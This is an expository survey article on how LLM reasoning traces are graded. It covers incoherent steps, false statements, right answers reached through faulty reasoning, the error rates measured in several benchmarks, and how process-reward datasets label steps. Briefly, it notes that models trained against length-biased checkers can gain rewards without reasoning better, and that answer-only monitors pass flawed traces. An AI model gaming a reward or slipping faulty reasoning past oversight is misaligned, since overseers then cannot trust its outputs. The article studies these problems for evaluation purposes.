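# Grading Model Reasoning: Incoherent Steps, False Statements and Wrong Answers

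## What can go wrong in a reasoning trace?

Large language models tend to do better on hard problems when they write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before answering. The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) divides each case into the user's query, the model's trace, and a final answer that a grader can compare with the known correct one.

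What counts as a step is partly a choice. Some researchers tell the model to number its steps, as Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) did in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* with three leading models and a set of hard physics questions. For traces without numbering, *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) mostly treats each sentence as a step, but splits a sentence when its clauses do different jobs, e.g. when the first half calculates a value and the second half announces a check. By this count, the reasoning model QwQ averaged 455.6 steps per problem on a set of competition mathematics. But each step had on average only 1.3 to 2.0 links to earlier steps, depending on the model and task, so a grader rarely needs the whole trace to judge one step.

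People grade traces for several purposes. One is to choose between answers. In Best-of-N, a developer samples N solutions to the same problem and keeps the one that a checker scores highest. In tree search, the checker scores candidate next steps, and the search continues from the most promising. The checker may be a process reward model (PRM), which is trained to score each step, or an LLM judge, which is a general language model with a grading prompt. Another purpose is training, where the same scores can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. Lee and Hockenmaier warn that if superficial features such as length affect the checker's scores, the model being trained can get rewards without reasoning any better.

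Auditing is a third purpose. One model reads another's trace and flags what looks wrong, as one layer in the oversight of AI systems. Yeadon and colleagues are most interested in traces that reach a correct answer through an error because, as in cheating, the output is acceptable but the process behind it is not. A monitor that checks only conclusions passes all of these traces. Finally, people learn from traces and build on them. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, mention debugging, education and agents that use software tools, where one bad intermediate step can cause harm later even if the final answer is right.

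Checking only the answer takes far less work than checking the reasoning, but in everyday use nobody has the correct answer to compare it with. Even when somebody does, a correct answer doesn't guarantee valid reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues list three ways a model can get the answer right without a valid argument: memorising the item, guessing luckily, or making an error whose effect cancels out.

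### Three failures in one small problem

The following question is easy to check. Pens cost 3 dollars each. Ana buys 4 and pays with a 20-dollar note. How much change does she get?

A trace that answers this question can fail in three ways. A structural fault is a problem with how a step relates to earlier steps or to the question. The step may lack a premise, fail to follow from earlier steps, contradict them, return to them or contribute nothing to the answer. A content fault is a statement that is false or contradicts the problem text, such as a misread number, a wrong fact or an arithmetic mistake. An answer error is a wrong final answer, regardless of whether the steps are sound. The six traces below show different combinations of these faults and errors.

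| Trace | Text of the trace | Structure | Content | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Each pen costs 3 dollars. 4 × 3 = 12. 20 − 12 = 8. The change is 8 dollars. | Good | True | Right |
| Misread price | Each pen costs 2 dollars. The four pens cost 8 dollars. 20 − 8 = 12. The change is 12 dollars. | Good | Price is false | Wrong |
| Even number | 4 × 3 = 12. 12 is even, so the change is 8 dollars. | Non sequitur | True | Right |
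| Bare answer | So the change is 8 dollars. | Unsupported jump | True | Right |
| Cancelling slips | 4 × 3 = 11. 20 − 11 = 8. The change is 8 dollars. | Good | Two false equations | Right |
| Cents | Each pen costs 300 cents. That is 12 quarters, or 30 dimes, or 60 nickels. 4 × 3 = 12. 20 − 12 = 8. The change is 8 dollars. | Tangent | True | Right |

Only the misread price makes the answer wrong. The model reasons correctly in that trace, but from a number that is not in the question. In the even-number trace every statement is true, but the evenness of 12 has no bearing on Ana's change, so the step is a non sequitur, meaning its claim does not follow from what came before. The bare answer is an unsupported jump, because the claim is true and derivable but the multiplication and subtraction that would justify it are missing. In the trace with cancelling slips, the model follows a sensible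 plan but executes it badly, writing 11 instead of 12 and then 8 instead of 9.

The trace about cents contains a tangent, a series of steps that does not help answer the question. The model returns to the problem in time to answer it. If it had kept converting coins and never returned, the tangent would have become a derailment, and there might have been no answer to grade.

These toy cases were chosen so that each failure can be seen without the others. The next section covers how often that happens in practice, but real traces do contain similar cases. Yeadon and colleagues describe a question about a violin with a mute on its bridge, which asked, in part, whether a certain resonance frequency moves up or down. The model answered "down", reasoning that an amplitude decreases. Amplitude was the wrong quantity to consider, but the answer was right because the mute's extra mass lowers the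 frequency. Another question asked how many values in a physical spectrum lie below 14. The model took two of the values to be exactly equal when they are about 11.79 and 11.85, but its count was correct because both are below 14.

### Validity and soundness

Logicians have long distinguished between whether a conclusion follows from its premises and whether those premises are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines a deductive argument as valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false, and as sound if it is valid and all its premises are true. Logic teaching notes from Stanford University add that "valid" and "invalid" apply only to arguments, and "true" and "false" only to statements.

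With the price misread as 2 dollars, the argument that reaches 12 dollars is valid but unsound, because it relies on a false premise. The argument "12 is even, so the change is 8 dollars" is invalid because its conclusion doesn't follow from its premise, even though both are true.

A sound argument cannot have a false conclusion, so a deductive trace that ends in a wrong answer must have a fault in its structure or its content. The only exception is when the answer key is wrong. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 physics questions in the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam and found that 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically defective. A right answer, however, does not show that the trace is sound, because a valid argument can reach a true conclusion from false premises. Suppose the model swaps the two numbers and writes that Ana buys 3 pens at 4 dollars each. Both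 premises are false, but every inference from them is valid and the change still comes to 8 dollars.

The logician's definition is limited when applied to traces because it covers only whether the premises guarantee the conclusion, not whether anyone has shown how. The facts in the question do guarantee that Ana gets 8 dollars back, so the bare answer, treated as an argument from the question, is valid and even sound. A grader could also make the even-number trace valid by ignoring the reason it gives and supplying a better one. To catch either fault, the grader has to judge the support that the model actually wrote down.

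### Four criteria for a step

For some time, each research group used its own terms for errors in reasoning traces. Lee and Hockenmaier found that researchers applied different criteria to factual questions and to mathematics, and proposed four that cover both: factuality, validity, coherence and utility. A step can fail more than one of them.

A step is factual if reliable sources support the factual information in it. Groundedness is a narrower form of factuality, which requires the step to agree with the query and any documents supplied with it. In one example, a retrieved document gives Einstein's year of birth as 1879, but a step gives it as 1789. In mathematics, a grounded step uses the numbers and constraints stated in the problem, so the misread price is a groundedness error. The wider form of factuality covers knowledge that the query does not supply, such as the fact that a dollar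 is 100 cents. A program can look up such facts, but subtle common-sense claims remain hard to verify.

Lee and Hockenmaier call a step valid if it contains no logical errors, and they note that researchers use the word in two ways. In work on factual and common-sense questions, it usually means entailment, i.e. the step follows from earlier steps or, on a looser reading, at least doesn't contradict them. (The even-number trace would be valid on the looser reading, since nothing in it contradicts anything else.) In mathematics and logic, validity more often means correctness, which includes accurate calculation. In this sense "4 × 3 = 11" is an invalid step, although a logician would call it a false statement.

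A step is coherent if earlier steps have supplied what it needs. For example, a trace is incoherent if it includes the instruction to add 42 to 16 but no earlier step explains where the 42 came from, even if 42 is correct. Shuffling the steps of a good trace is an easy way to make it incoherent, because some steps then come before their premises, though each can still be deduced from the query. A bare answer can likewise be valid but fails this criterion because no steps lead to it, so coherence needs to be listed separately from validity.

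It is also the most subjective of the four, because readers differ on what a writer may leave out. Lee and Hockenmaier point to two annotation projects that used the same collection of science explanations but disagreed on whether the step "A part of something is present in that something" was necessary. Few adults would want the subtraction spelled out for Ana's change, but a teacher marking a seven-year-old's homework might insist on it.

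A step has utility if it helps the model reach the correct answer. One way to measure this is by progress along a known solution. In the Game of 24, where the player makes 24 from four numbers, the step 5 + 7 = 12 is useful if it belongs to a solution such as 5 + 7 = 12, 12 − 6 = 6, 6 × 4 = 24. A more general way is to estimate the step's value by having the model continue from it many times and measuring how often the continuations reach the correct answer, or how well they score. This requires only the final answer and no human labels, so it is easy to do at scale.

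Developers first adopted utility scores as an inexpensive substitute for validity because they assumed that useful steps are mostly valid. This assumption fails when a step is wrong but the model still reaches the correct answer. For example, the step "12 is even, so the change is 8 dollars" would score very well on utility because almost any continuation from it ends in 8. Conversely, the conversion of 300 cents into nickels is true and follows from the earlier steps, but it doesn't help the model reach the answer.

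The four criteria correspond only loosely to the three failures. Factual errors are faults of content, while incoherence is a fault of structure. Validity can involve both, depending on whether a paper counts calculation under it. Utility covers tangents, which are structural faults, but is measured by their effect on the answer.

### Borderline cases

Arithmetic slips are the most common source of confusion because they are both false statements and bad inferences. Someone who writes "4 × 3 = 11" has stated something false and has also inferred the wrong product from 4 and 3. A dataset that counts these slips as logical errors will therefore report many more reasoning faults than one that counts them as factual errors, even when the traces are identical.

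*Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) separates mathematical errors from logical inconsistencies by changing what the judge sees. The method first identifies each step's premises, defined as the smallest set of earlier steps from which a judge can verify it. An LLM judge then checks the step in isolation for mathematical errors, such as a slip in multiplication, and checks it alongside only its premises for logical inconsistencies, such as a conclusion that does not follow. However, in the even-number trace, the smallest set that verifies "the change is 8 dollars" is the product 12 together with the facts of the question. That set excludes the remark about evenness, so a judge working strictly from it could pass the step.

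The same paper gives the clearest account of inherited errors, which Mukherjee and colleagues call accumulation errors. An inherited error is a false step that follows correctly from an earlier false step. After the other two tests, they trace the links between steps to find any that are correct in themselves but have at least one incorrect premise. In the misread-price trace, "The four pens cost 8 dollars" and "The change is 12 dollars" are both false, but both follow correctly from a price of 2 dollars. The trace therefore contains three false statements but only one mistake, which is misreading the price. A grader who counts false statements will judge the trace harshly, and more so the longer the model reasons correctly from that mistake.

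A step can inherit a fault from an earlier step even when the earlier step's claim is true. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) reproduces a trace in which a model must decide, from a short list of facts, whether to reject the hypothesis that the ship TS Leda was not Norwegian. One fact is that some quiet, seaworthy ships have powerful steam turbine engines. The model reads "some" as "all", concludes that the Leda has such engines, and builds its next step on that conclusion. Its verdict is still right, because another fact states that the ship was Norwegian. The paper marks the engine step as a fallacy and the next step as propagating the error, and warns that a student model trained on the trace would learn the fallacy as a legitimate move. Yet the engine claim is true, since according to the listed facts only ships with such engines carry stabilizers, and the Leda carried them. The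 engine step therefore has a structural fault but no content fault, and the next step rests on a true premise that the trace has not proved.

Schemes that sort steps by truth alone have trouble with a step whose premise and conclusion are both true but unconnected. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), a study of logic puzzles, classifies steps by whether their premise and conclusion are correct. A sound step validly derives a correct conclusion from a correct premise. A deductive failure has a correct premise and an incorrect conclusion, a compounded failure has an incorrect premise and an incorrect conclusion, and fortuitous correctness is a correct conclusion drawn from a flawed premise. The unconnected step has no obvious place among these four, though a finer label for insufficient evidence could catch it. Compounded failure covers both inherited errors, where the inference from the incorrect premise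 is valid, and steps where the inference is also bad.

Grading prompts can add to the confusion. *NeuReasoner* (2026) includes a prompt that instructs an LLM judge to flag arithmetic mistakes, invented values and non sequiturs as errors, name the type of each error, and leave circular reasoning to a separate check. But the prompt also instructs the judge to consider only whether a statement is factually or mathematically false. A judge that followed this last instruction literally would have to pass the even-number trace, which the instruction about non sequiturs requires it to flag.

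Human graders have the same difficulty. Yeadon and colleagues ran a pilot in which six annotators marked 18 physics traces for coherence, type of error and the first false step. The most common coherence label made up 92.2% of judgements, and the team dropped both coherence and error type. Nearly all the traces may have been coherent, or the annotators may have lacked a usable idea of incoherence, and the pilot was too small to tell which. In the main study, an unsupported but plausible claim does not count as false, so the bare answer "So the change is 8 dollars" would pass.

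From here on, we classify faults by what a reader must look at to see them. A fault is one of content if the question, the single step and ordinary knowledge are enough to show that the step is false. Content faults include arithmetic slips and misread numbers. If the reader has to look at the neighbouring steps to see what is wrong, the fault is structural. Inherited errors are the exception. They are false but follow from earlier steps, so we label them separately and attribute the fault to the step that introduced the falsehood. A contradiction is structural, and if either of the conflicting statements is false on its own, that statement is also a content fault. A supposition such as "Suppose the pens cost 2 dollars" is not a fault, because it is a legitimate way to explore a problem. Yeadon and colleagues likewise exempt exploration but still count any false claim the model makes while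 exploring. We use "validity" to mean only that a step follows from its premises, and we note where researchers use the word more broadly, as Nwadike and colleagues do for steps that are both locally correct and consistent with one another.

Faithfulness is separate from all of these. Nwadike and colleagues call a trace faithful when it reflects the information the model relied on to reach its answer. They propose testing this by changing a step that should matter and checking whether the answer changes too. A model that had memorised the answer to Ana's question could generate the sound trace without relying on any of it. A faithful trace may also contain a mistake, if the model relied on that mistake to reach its answer.

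## How often do right answers rest on faulty reasoning?

The usual measure is the trace error rate, the share of correctly answered problems whose trace contains at least one wrong step. Measured rates range from 0.5% to more than 90%. Part of this range comes from how difficult the problems are and much of the rest from how strict the grader is, so a rate means little unless the reader knows who graded the traces and how.

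### The first wrong step

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, had human experts mark 3,400 solutions that twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote to mathematics problems. The problems came from four public test sets and ranged from grade-school word problems to olympiad questions. Some models put a line break after every equation and others wrote long paragraphs, so another model first redivided each solution into steps of similar size.

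The annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics and could consult a reference solution. They looked for the earliest wrong step or reported that there was none. Three of them marked each solution, and the team added a fourth and a fifth if necessary until three agreed. If no three of the five agreed, the team discarded the solution, which happened to about 30% of them.

One solution shows why the annotators stopped at the first error. The problem is to find a whole number n between 0 and 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. The model correctly reduces 568° to 208°, but then uses the identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which is false because it lacks a minus sign. This gives cos(−28°). The next step correctly turns that into cos 28°, since an angle and its negative have the same cosine, but it starts from a wrong expression. Zheng and colleagues considered it debatable whether such steps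 count as correct, and marking only the first error let them avoid the question.

A program can take the same test by naming the first wrong step or declaring the solution free of error. Zheng and colleagues score it with a number they call F1, which is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on faulty solutions (a) and its accuracy on fault-free ones (b):

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two accuracies. A checker with 90% accuracy on fault-free solutions and 30% on faulty ones gets 45, where an ordinary average would give 60. A checker that approves everything gets 0. Elsewhere in machine learning, F1 usually means the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The best checker in the original study, OpenAI's o1-mini, averaged 87.9 over the four sets. Researchers were still using both the test and the score in September 2026, for example in *Learning Process Rewards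 via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026).

The team selected equal numbers of right and wrong answers from each test set. Among the right answers, the annotators found a wrong step in:

- 7 of 200 on GSM8K, the grade-school set (3.5%)
- 94 of 500 on MATH, a set of competition problems (18.8%)
- 161 of 500 on OlympiadBench (32.2%)
- 259 of 500 on Omni-MATH, another olympiad-level set (51.8%)

The rate rose with difficulty for every model. The true rates may be even higher, because the discarded 30% of solutions probably included a disproportionate share of faulty ones. Annotators found it harder to agree on faulty solutions. Among the Omni-MATH solutions that the team kept, the first three annotators were unanimous on 48% of the faulty ones and 80% of the fault-free ones. However, these rates are for open models from 2024, some of them very small, so they are weak evidence about current models.

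These figures also don't show how often the structure of the reasoning was at fault. Zheng and colleagues told the annotators to count wrong calculations, misapplied concepts, invalid deductions and missing justifications alike. They did not ask for the type of each error because they thought sorting errors by type was intractable.

### Newer models and written proofs

For newer models, the best evidence comes from mathematical proofs. A model writes a proof for a reader, so it may be tidier than the preceding reasoning trace, but it has to justify its conclusion, and graders can judge whether it does.

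Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, recruited 13 judges who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the final stages of selection for it. The judges graded 5,062 proofs by six models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found 43% of them correct. For 112 problems from a benchmark that normally checks only the final answer, the judges graded the reasoning only in solutions that had the right answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell by just 8% when a correct proof was also required, while o3's fell by almost 30%, so leading models from the same year can evidently differ a great deal in how often their right answers rest on good arguments.

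A second judge regraded about a tenth of the proofs and agreed with the first in 90.4% of cases. If judges err independently, each with probability p, two of them agree with probability (1 − p)² + p². Setting this equal to 0.904 gives a p of about 5%, which is not negligible compared with Gemini's 8%. But in most disagreements one judge had overlooked an error, so the corpus is more likely to understate the losses than to exaggerate them. The labels are only "correct" and "incorrect", so we can't tell from them what share of the faults was structural.

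*Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) separates reasoning faults by type. Its benchmark, IneqMath, has 200 test problems written by olympiad medallists. Each problem asks for either the best possible constant in an inequality or the relation between two expressions, so a program can check the answer. The prompt also asks for rigorous steps. One LLM judge checks the answer, and four others each look for a particular fault in the steps. A solution counts as correct overall only if it passes all five judges.

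Across 29 models, an average of 43.0% of answers were right, but only 5.0% of solutions passed all five judges, so nearly nine in ten right answers came with at least one fault. xAI's Grok 3 mini had the most right answers (71.5%), but only 6.0% of its solutions passed all five judges. OpenAI's o3 got 37.0% of answers right and passed all five judges on 21.0%, so about 43% of its right answers had a faulty derivation. Larger models gave more right answers, but their solutions were hardly more likely to pass all five judges. Longer reasoning didn't help much either. The share of o1's solutions that passed was 8.0% whether Sheng and colleagues allowed it 5,000 tokens or 40,000.

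| Fault | Example | Average failure rate | Judge's agreement with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical gap | States the best constant without deriving it | 85.0% | 96% |
| Toy case | Concludes that an inequality always holds because it holds for 1, 2 and 3 | 59.7% | 91% |
| Approximation | Replaces √2 with 1.414 in an exact argument | 26.9% | 96% |
| Miscalculation | Gets the arithmetic wrong after substituting numbers | 6.8% | 71% |

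Logical gaps and toy cases are structural faults, and miscalculations are content faults. Approximation lies between them, because "√2 is about 1.414" is true but an exact conclusion doesn't follow from it. The rates don't show what share of faults is structural, since one solution can fail several judges and the averages include solutions with wrong answers. Still, logical gaps were about twelve times as common as miscalculations. The judge for miscalculations was by far the least reliable of the four, but even if all of its disagreements with the human labels were miscalculations it had missed, miscalculations would still be far rarer than logical gaps.

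A grader that expects a proof to spell out more will find more gaps. Sheng and colleagues' judge flags missing transitions and vague derivations, but Dekoninck and colleagues told their judges which omissions a correct proof could contain, to stop them from grading too strictly. This difference may partly explain why o3 lost a larger share of its right answers on IneqMath, though the problems also differed.

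*QEDBENCH* (2026) extends this kind of grading to university-level proofs and to newer models, including Gemini 3.0 Pro, GPT-5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Human experts scored the proofs, with a pass mark of 0.9. On problems that can be solved by a standard procedure, such as separating the variables in an equation, the models scored close to the maximum. In analysis, they often averaged around 0.88 but passed less often than this suggests, because many proofs scored about 0.75. Those proofs looked plausible but contained a few subtle but fatal logical gaps, so the paper's description of them as "structurally sound" can only refer to their outline.

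### Checking every step with a program

Human experts overlook errors, and LLM judges are only as reliable as their agreement with human experts. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, avoided relying on either by using problems that a program can check completely. The problems come from iGSM, a synthetic benchmark that resembles grade-school mathematics. Because a program generates each problem, the quantities that every step should use are also known.

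In one example, each manatee has 18 ileums, each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than that, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as a marsh has manatees. The question is how many organs a salt marsh has. The trace should calculate 21 manatees per marsh and 21 salivary glands per manatee, add 21 and 18 to get the organs per manatee, and multiply the result by 21. The benchmark keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23, so the sum is 16 and the answer is 14. The problem also gives an irrelevant number, the count of walruses in an estuary.

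The checker tests whether the trace defines each name before using it, whether each step uses exactly the quantities the problem prescribes, whether the arithmetic is right, and whether the last step defines the quantity the problem asks for. Puduppully and colleagues call a trace valid if it passes all these tests. This meaning of "valid" is broader than the one used in logic because it also covers arithmetic and even formatting.

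Researchers trained a 124-million-parameter model from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations. Every training trace was valid and had no unnecessary steps. They then tested the model on 4,096 problems at each level of difficulty, including longer problems with 20 to 23 operations. At 15 operations, the model answered 98.8% of problems correctly, and only 0.5% of the right answers had an invalid trace. At 20 operations, 83.3% of answers were right, and 7.5% of those had an invalid trace. At 23, the figures were 58.0% and 31.6%.

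The trace error rate rises with difficulty here, as it does in ProcessBench, and the counts at each level help to explain why. From 20 to 23 operations, the number of invalid traces almost tripled, from 810 to 2,361, while the fraction of them that still ended in the right answer stayed at roughly a third. More right answers therefore rested on faulty reasoning because the model made more mistakes, not because its invalid traces became more likely to reach the right answer.

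Of the 750 right answers with invalid traces at 23 operations, 366 had a fault that was visible in the trace alone. Nearly all of these were traces that the checker could not parse, and not one was an arithmetic error. The other 384 (51.2%) passed every syntactic and arithmetic check and failed only when the program compared them with the problem. In all but seven of them, a step used the wrong quantities. The answer survived in one of four ways:

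- In 234 traces, the wrong quantities happened to give the right value, for instance because two quantities were both 21.
- In 119, the model later multiplied the wrong value by zero.
- In 20, the wrong value affected the answer, which came out right by coincidence.
- In 4, the model never used the wrong value again.

The 234 traces in the first group have a structural fault but no false value. In each, a step derives a true number from an irrelevant quantity, as the even-number trace did with Ana's change. Another 14 traces have a structural fault because they use a name before defining it or define it twice. Together these make up about a third of the invalid traces with right answers. Nearly half cannot be classified because they don't parse, and most of the rest contain both a false value and a bad connection.

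A second model trained in the same way, and a third trained for twice as long, had similar trace error rates at 23 operations (about 32% and 29%), so the result does not depend on a single training run. But it would be a mistake to apply these rates to large models, because the models tested are tiny by current standards, and Puduppully and colleagues warn against direct extrapolation. The benchmark also makes it unusually easy to reach the right answer despite an error, since there are only 23 possible answers and about 15% of answers are zero. The checker does not verify which operation a step performs, so a trace can still pass if a step adds two numbers that it should have multiplied.

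### Training on damaged traces

If invalid traces often accompany right answers, the answers may not depend much on the traces. Puduppully and colleagues tested this by damaging the traces in the training data. For some models, they replaced the opening sentences of each trace with one block containing the same fragments in random order, and left the later sentences intact. For others, they substituted the trace of an unrelated problem, in one case matched for the number of operations. One model learned to give the answer with no trace.

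| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| First 50% shuffled | 93.5% | 42.9% | 18.4% | 15.0% |
| First 75% shuffled | 83.1% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All shuffled | 66.6% | 4.8% | 1.8% | 1.2% |
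| Swapped | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| Swapped, same length | 81.4% | 19.2% | 16.1% | 17.1% |
| No trace | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

The table gives the percentage of right answers. A model that always answers zero would score about 15%, so scores near that level show no ability to solve the problems. When the most heavily shuffled models score near zero, it is because they mostly fail to stop writing on long problems.

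None of the models trained on shuffled or swapped traces produced a valid trace. Yet the model trained with 10% shuffling was as accurate at every level as the model trained on clean traces. With 30% shuffling, the model still answered 74.9% of 15-operation problems correctly, three times as many as the model without a trace, so its traces were useful even though the checker rejected all of them. Such traces can be useful because the scrambled block still contains the right names and values and the sentences after it are still well formed, which preserves much of the calculation.

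A model that writes a swapped trace, meaning one that belongs to a different problem, can still answer about 82% of problems correctly. But a model that writes no trace does slightly better, at 87.6%, so the swapped trace contributes nothing to the answer. The average is also high because most of the problems are short. The swapped model correctly answered nearly every problem with up to four operations but only a fifth of those with 15. On short problems, it can apparently compute the answer directly from the question, an example of what Lee and Hockenmaier call shortcut reasoning. It cannot do this on long problems, where the content of the trace matters a great deal.

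The training data also affects how many needless steps a model writes. After training on traces without needless steps, a model produced traces without them for 99.9% of 15-operation problems. When every training trace instead computed all the quantities in the problem, the share fell to 40.2%. The first model wrote so few needless steps partly because the benchmark always asks for the last quantity in the chain. When Puduppully and colleagues kept the text of the problems but asked about a different quantity, the share of its right answers to 20-operation problems that contained a needless step rose from 0.4% to 3.7%. In a version with more irrelevant sentences, it rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Most of the extra steps led towards the answer to the original question. These tangents consist of true statements, so a grader who looks only for false ones would miss them.

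### Wrong answers after coherent reasoning

A wrong answer can also follow a trace in which no error is found, although a sound deductive trace cannot end in a wrong answer. In ProcessBench, annotators found a wrong answer with no wrong step before it in less than 1% of cases, mostly on olympiad-level problems, and Zheng and colleagues discarded these. In the iGSM study, 109 of the 1,720 wrong answers at 23 operations (6.3%) had a trace that passed the checker. These traces may well contain a wrong operation, which the checker cannot detect.

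Traces much more often lead coherently from a false premise to a wrong answer, as when a model misreads the price of Ana's pens. Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025) provide figures for this in *Beg to Differ*, based on about 65,000 traces. Six models answered multiple-choice questions, mainly on history, politics and general facts, in English, Spanish, Hindi, Arabic, Ukrainian and Korean. The team translated the traces into English, removed the final answer, and had an LLM judge infer which option the remaining text supported. They counted a trace as inconsistent if the judge's option differed from the model's or if the text was inconclusive.

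When the model's answer was wrong, the inconsistency rate was between 3.4% and 12.9% in English, depending on the model, and between 18.0% and 28.1% in Korean. So most wrong answers followed from the reasoning before them. When the answer was right, the rate was lower, at 0.6% to 2.0% in English and 6.3% to 8.9% in Korean. The judge does not check whether the reasoning is true, so these rates don't measure how often traces contain errors. For example, a trace that argues for the right option from an invented date counts as consistent.

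A mismatch between the reasoning and the answer is a structural fault by definition. Of the errors the judge labelled within the traces, 24% were ambiguous facts, 23% were unsupported claims and 18% were illogical leaps. Only the leaps are clearly structural. An unsupported claim may be a missing premise, but one of the paper's examples is a statement, made without data, that Africa has the highest population growth. Anyone answering a factual question from memory has to make statements like that.

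The same example casts some doubt on the judge. The trace rejects option A and argues for option D, but the judge labels it as supporting A. On the 24 traces where two human annotators agreed, the judge chose the same option as they did only 62.5% of the time, so a rate of 1% or 2% could consist largely of the judge's mistakes. The gap between English and Korean is larger, but part of it may come from the translation, which the team checked in detail only for 30 Spanish examples.

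Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026), in *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, compared coherence with correctness across whole models. They gave seven models 975 questions from four datasets and scored the responses on six dimensions. A small language model scored local coherence by checking each pair of neighbouring sentences for contradictions. Across the 28 combinations of model and dataset, coherence had almost no correlation with the share of right answers (r = −0.083). Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, had the highest overall coherence score (0.860) and the lowest share of right answers (42.6%).

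This is only weak support for the other evidence that coherence and correctness are separate properties. With only 28 data points, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.435 to 0.291, so a moderate correlation in either direction is still possible. The analysis also compares averages, so it cannot show whether a given model's more coherent traces are more often right. The score covers only neighbouring sentences, so it misses contradictions between sentences that are further apart. A one-sentence response automatically gets a perfect score, whether it is right or wrong.

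## What do step-labelled datasets record?

A process reward model learns to recognise bad steps from labelled examples. If one label covers both false statements and steps that don't follow, the model's score will mix them too. Most large datasets use a single label for both. Some record only where a trace first goes wrong, and others record whether a model can still reach the right answer from a given step, which is sometimes possible even when the step is false.

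### Three ratings in PRM800K

The best-known collection of human labels is PRM800K, which researchers at OpenAI introduced in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). It has about 800,000 labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to problems from the MATH dataset. Annotators rated each step +1 (positive), 0 (neutral) or −1 (negative).

Under OpenAI's labelling instructions, a step is positive if nothing in it is wrong, a reader can verify it in about 30 seconds, it fits the steps before it, and a smart person might reasonably try it. The last condition allows for sensible attempts that fail later, because OpenAI wanted models to learn to recover from them. A neutral step is correct but adds nothing, like a restatement of the problem or a remark that it is hard. For example, a model looking for the last digit of 2^10000 might work out the last digits of 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. These steps start out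 positive but become neutral somewhere between the sixth and the tenth power, because the model keeps listing digits instead of pointing out the pattern.

An annotator could give a step a negative rating because it was false, or so poorly explained that checking it would take pencil and paper. The step might also be off topic, circular or a non sequitur, or it might lead toward an obvious dead end or rely on a missing picture. Only falsity is clearly a content fault, and the published records include the rating but not the reason for it.

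Under these instructions, "Each pen costs 2 dollars" would get −1 for its content, and "12 is even, so the change is 8 dollars" would also get −1, for its structure. The bare answer would get −1 too, because a final answer has to follow clearly from the reasoning before it. The conversion of 300 cents into nickels would probably get 0, so the neutral rating does identify some tangents.

Omissions are awkward to label because they have no step of their own. In one example from the instructions, a model solves x² + x = 0 by factoring it into x(x + 1) = 0, dividing by x "if x is not 0", and answering x = −1. It never returns to the case x = 0. The division is acceptable as stated, so the answer gets the negative rating.

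Later datasets have copied these criteria. *VersaPRM* (2025), which extends step labels to subjects other than mathematics, uses the categories GOOD, OK and BAD with almost the same four conditions. It also counts a step as BAD if checking it would take too much effort, even if the step is true.

### Stopping at the first error

In the second phase of PRM800K, annotators stopped rating a solution once they found a wrong step. Many other projects also look only for the first error. *AutoPRM* (2024) used a definition from 2022, under which annotators looked for the first step that was incorrect or that made the right solution unreachable unless the model revised it. All steps before that step counted as correct and all steps after it as incorrect.

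A more recent definition comes from Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*. A step is wrong if its conclusion is false "or does not follow from the preceding context". This covers content faults and structural faults, but joins them with an "or", so the label can't show which one occurred. Jia and colleagues regard the correctness of later steps as ill-defined, because those steps inherit the error. They therefore label the beginning of a trace up to each step, rather than the step alone. Let y(t) be 0 if the first t steps contain no error and 1 if they contain at least one. Then

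y(t + 1) ≥ y(t)

because adding steps can't remove an error that is already there. The labels of a trace are a run of zeros followed by a run of ones, and the position of the switch describes them completely. A trace of 20 steps can have only 21 different labellings. If annotators judged every step separately, there would be 2²⁰, or more than a million.

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, show what this means for training. In the standard method, if the first error is at step j, the checker learns to maximise

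log P(step j is wrong) + Σ log P(step t is right), summed over all t < j.

This expression includes no step after j. Other projects mark the later steps as incorrect, but that adds no information either, because an inherited error, a new mistake and a successful repair all get the same label.

Suppose a model misreads the price of Ana's pens as 2 dollars, works out a cost of 8 dollars, and continues "8 is even, so the change is 12 dollars". A first-error label records the misread price, a content fault, but omits the non sequitur that follows, a structural fault. Even if annotators noted the type of every first error, the totals would undercount faults that tend to come later, so they would not show which faults are common.

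When labelling stops at the first error, the unlabelled part of the trace is probably largest on hard problems. Sun, Du and colleagues (2025) located the first error in 22,000 wrong solutions and found that it tended to come earlier on harder problems (*An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*).

### Monte Carlo labels

Human labels are expensive, so many developers infer them from final answers. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer, and estimate it by sampling:

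1. Take a problem with a known answer and a model's solution to it, divided into steps.
2. Cut the solution off after the step to be labelled. Give the question and the remaining steps to a language model called the completer.
3. Have the completer write K continuations, each ending in an answer.
4. Compare these answers with the known one. The soft label is the share that are right. The hard label is 1 if at least one is right and 0 if none is.

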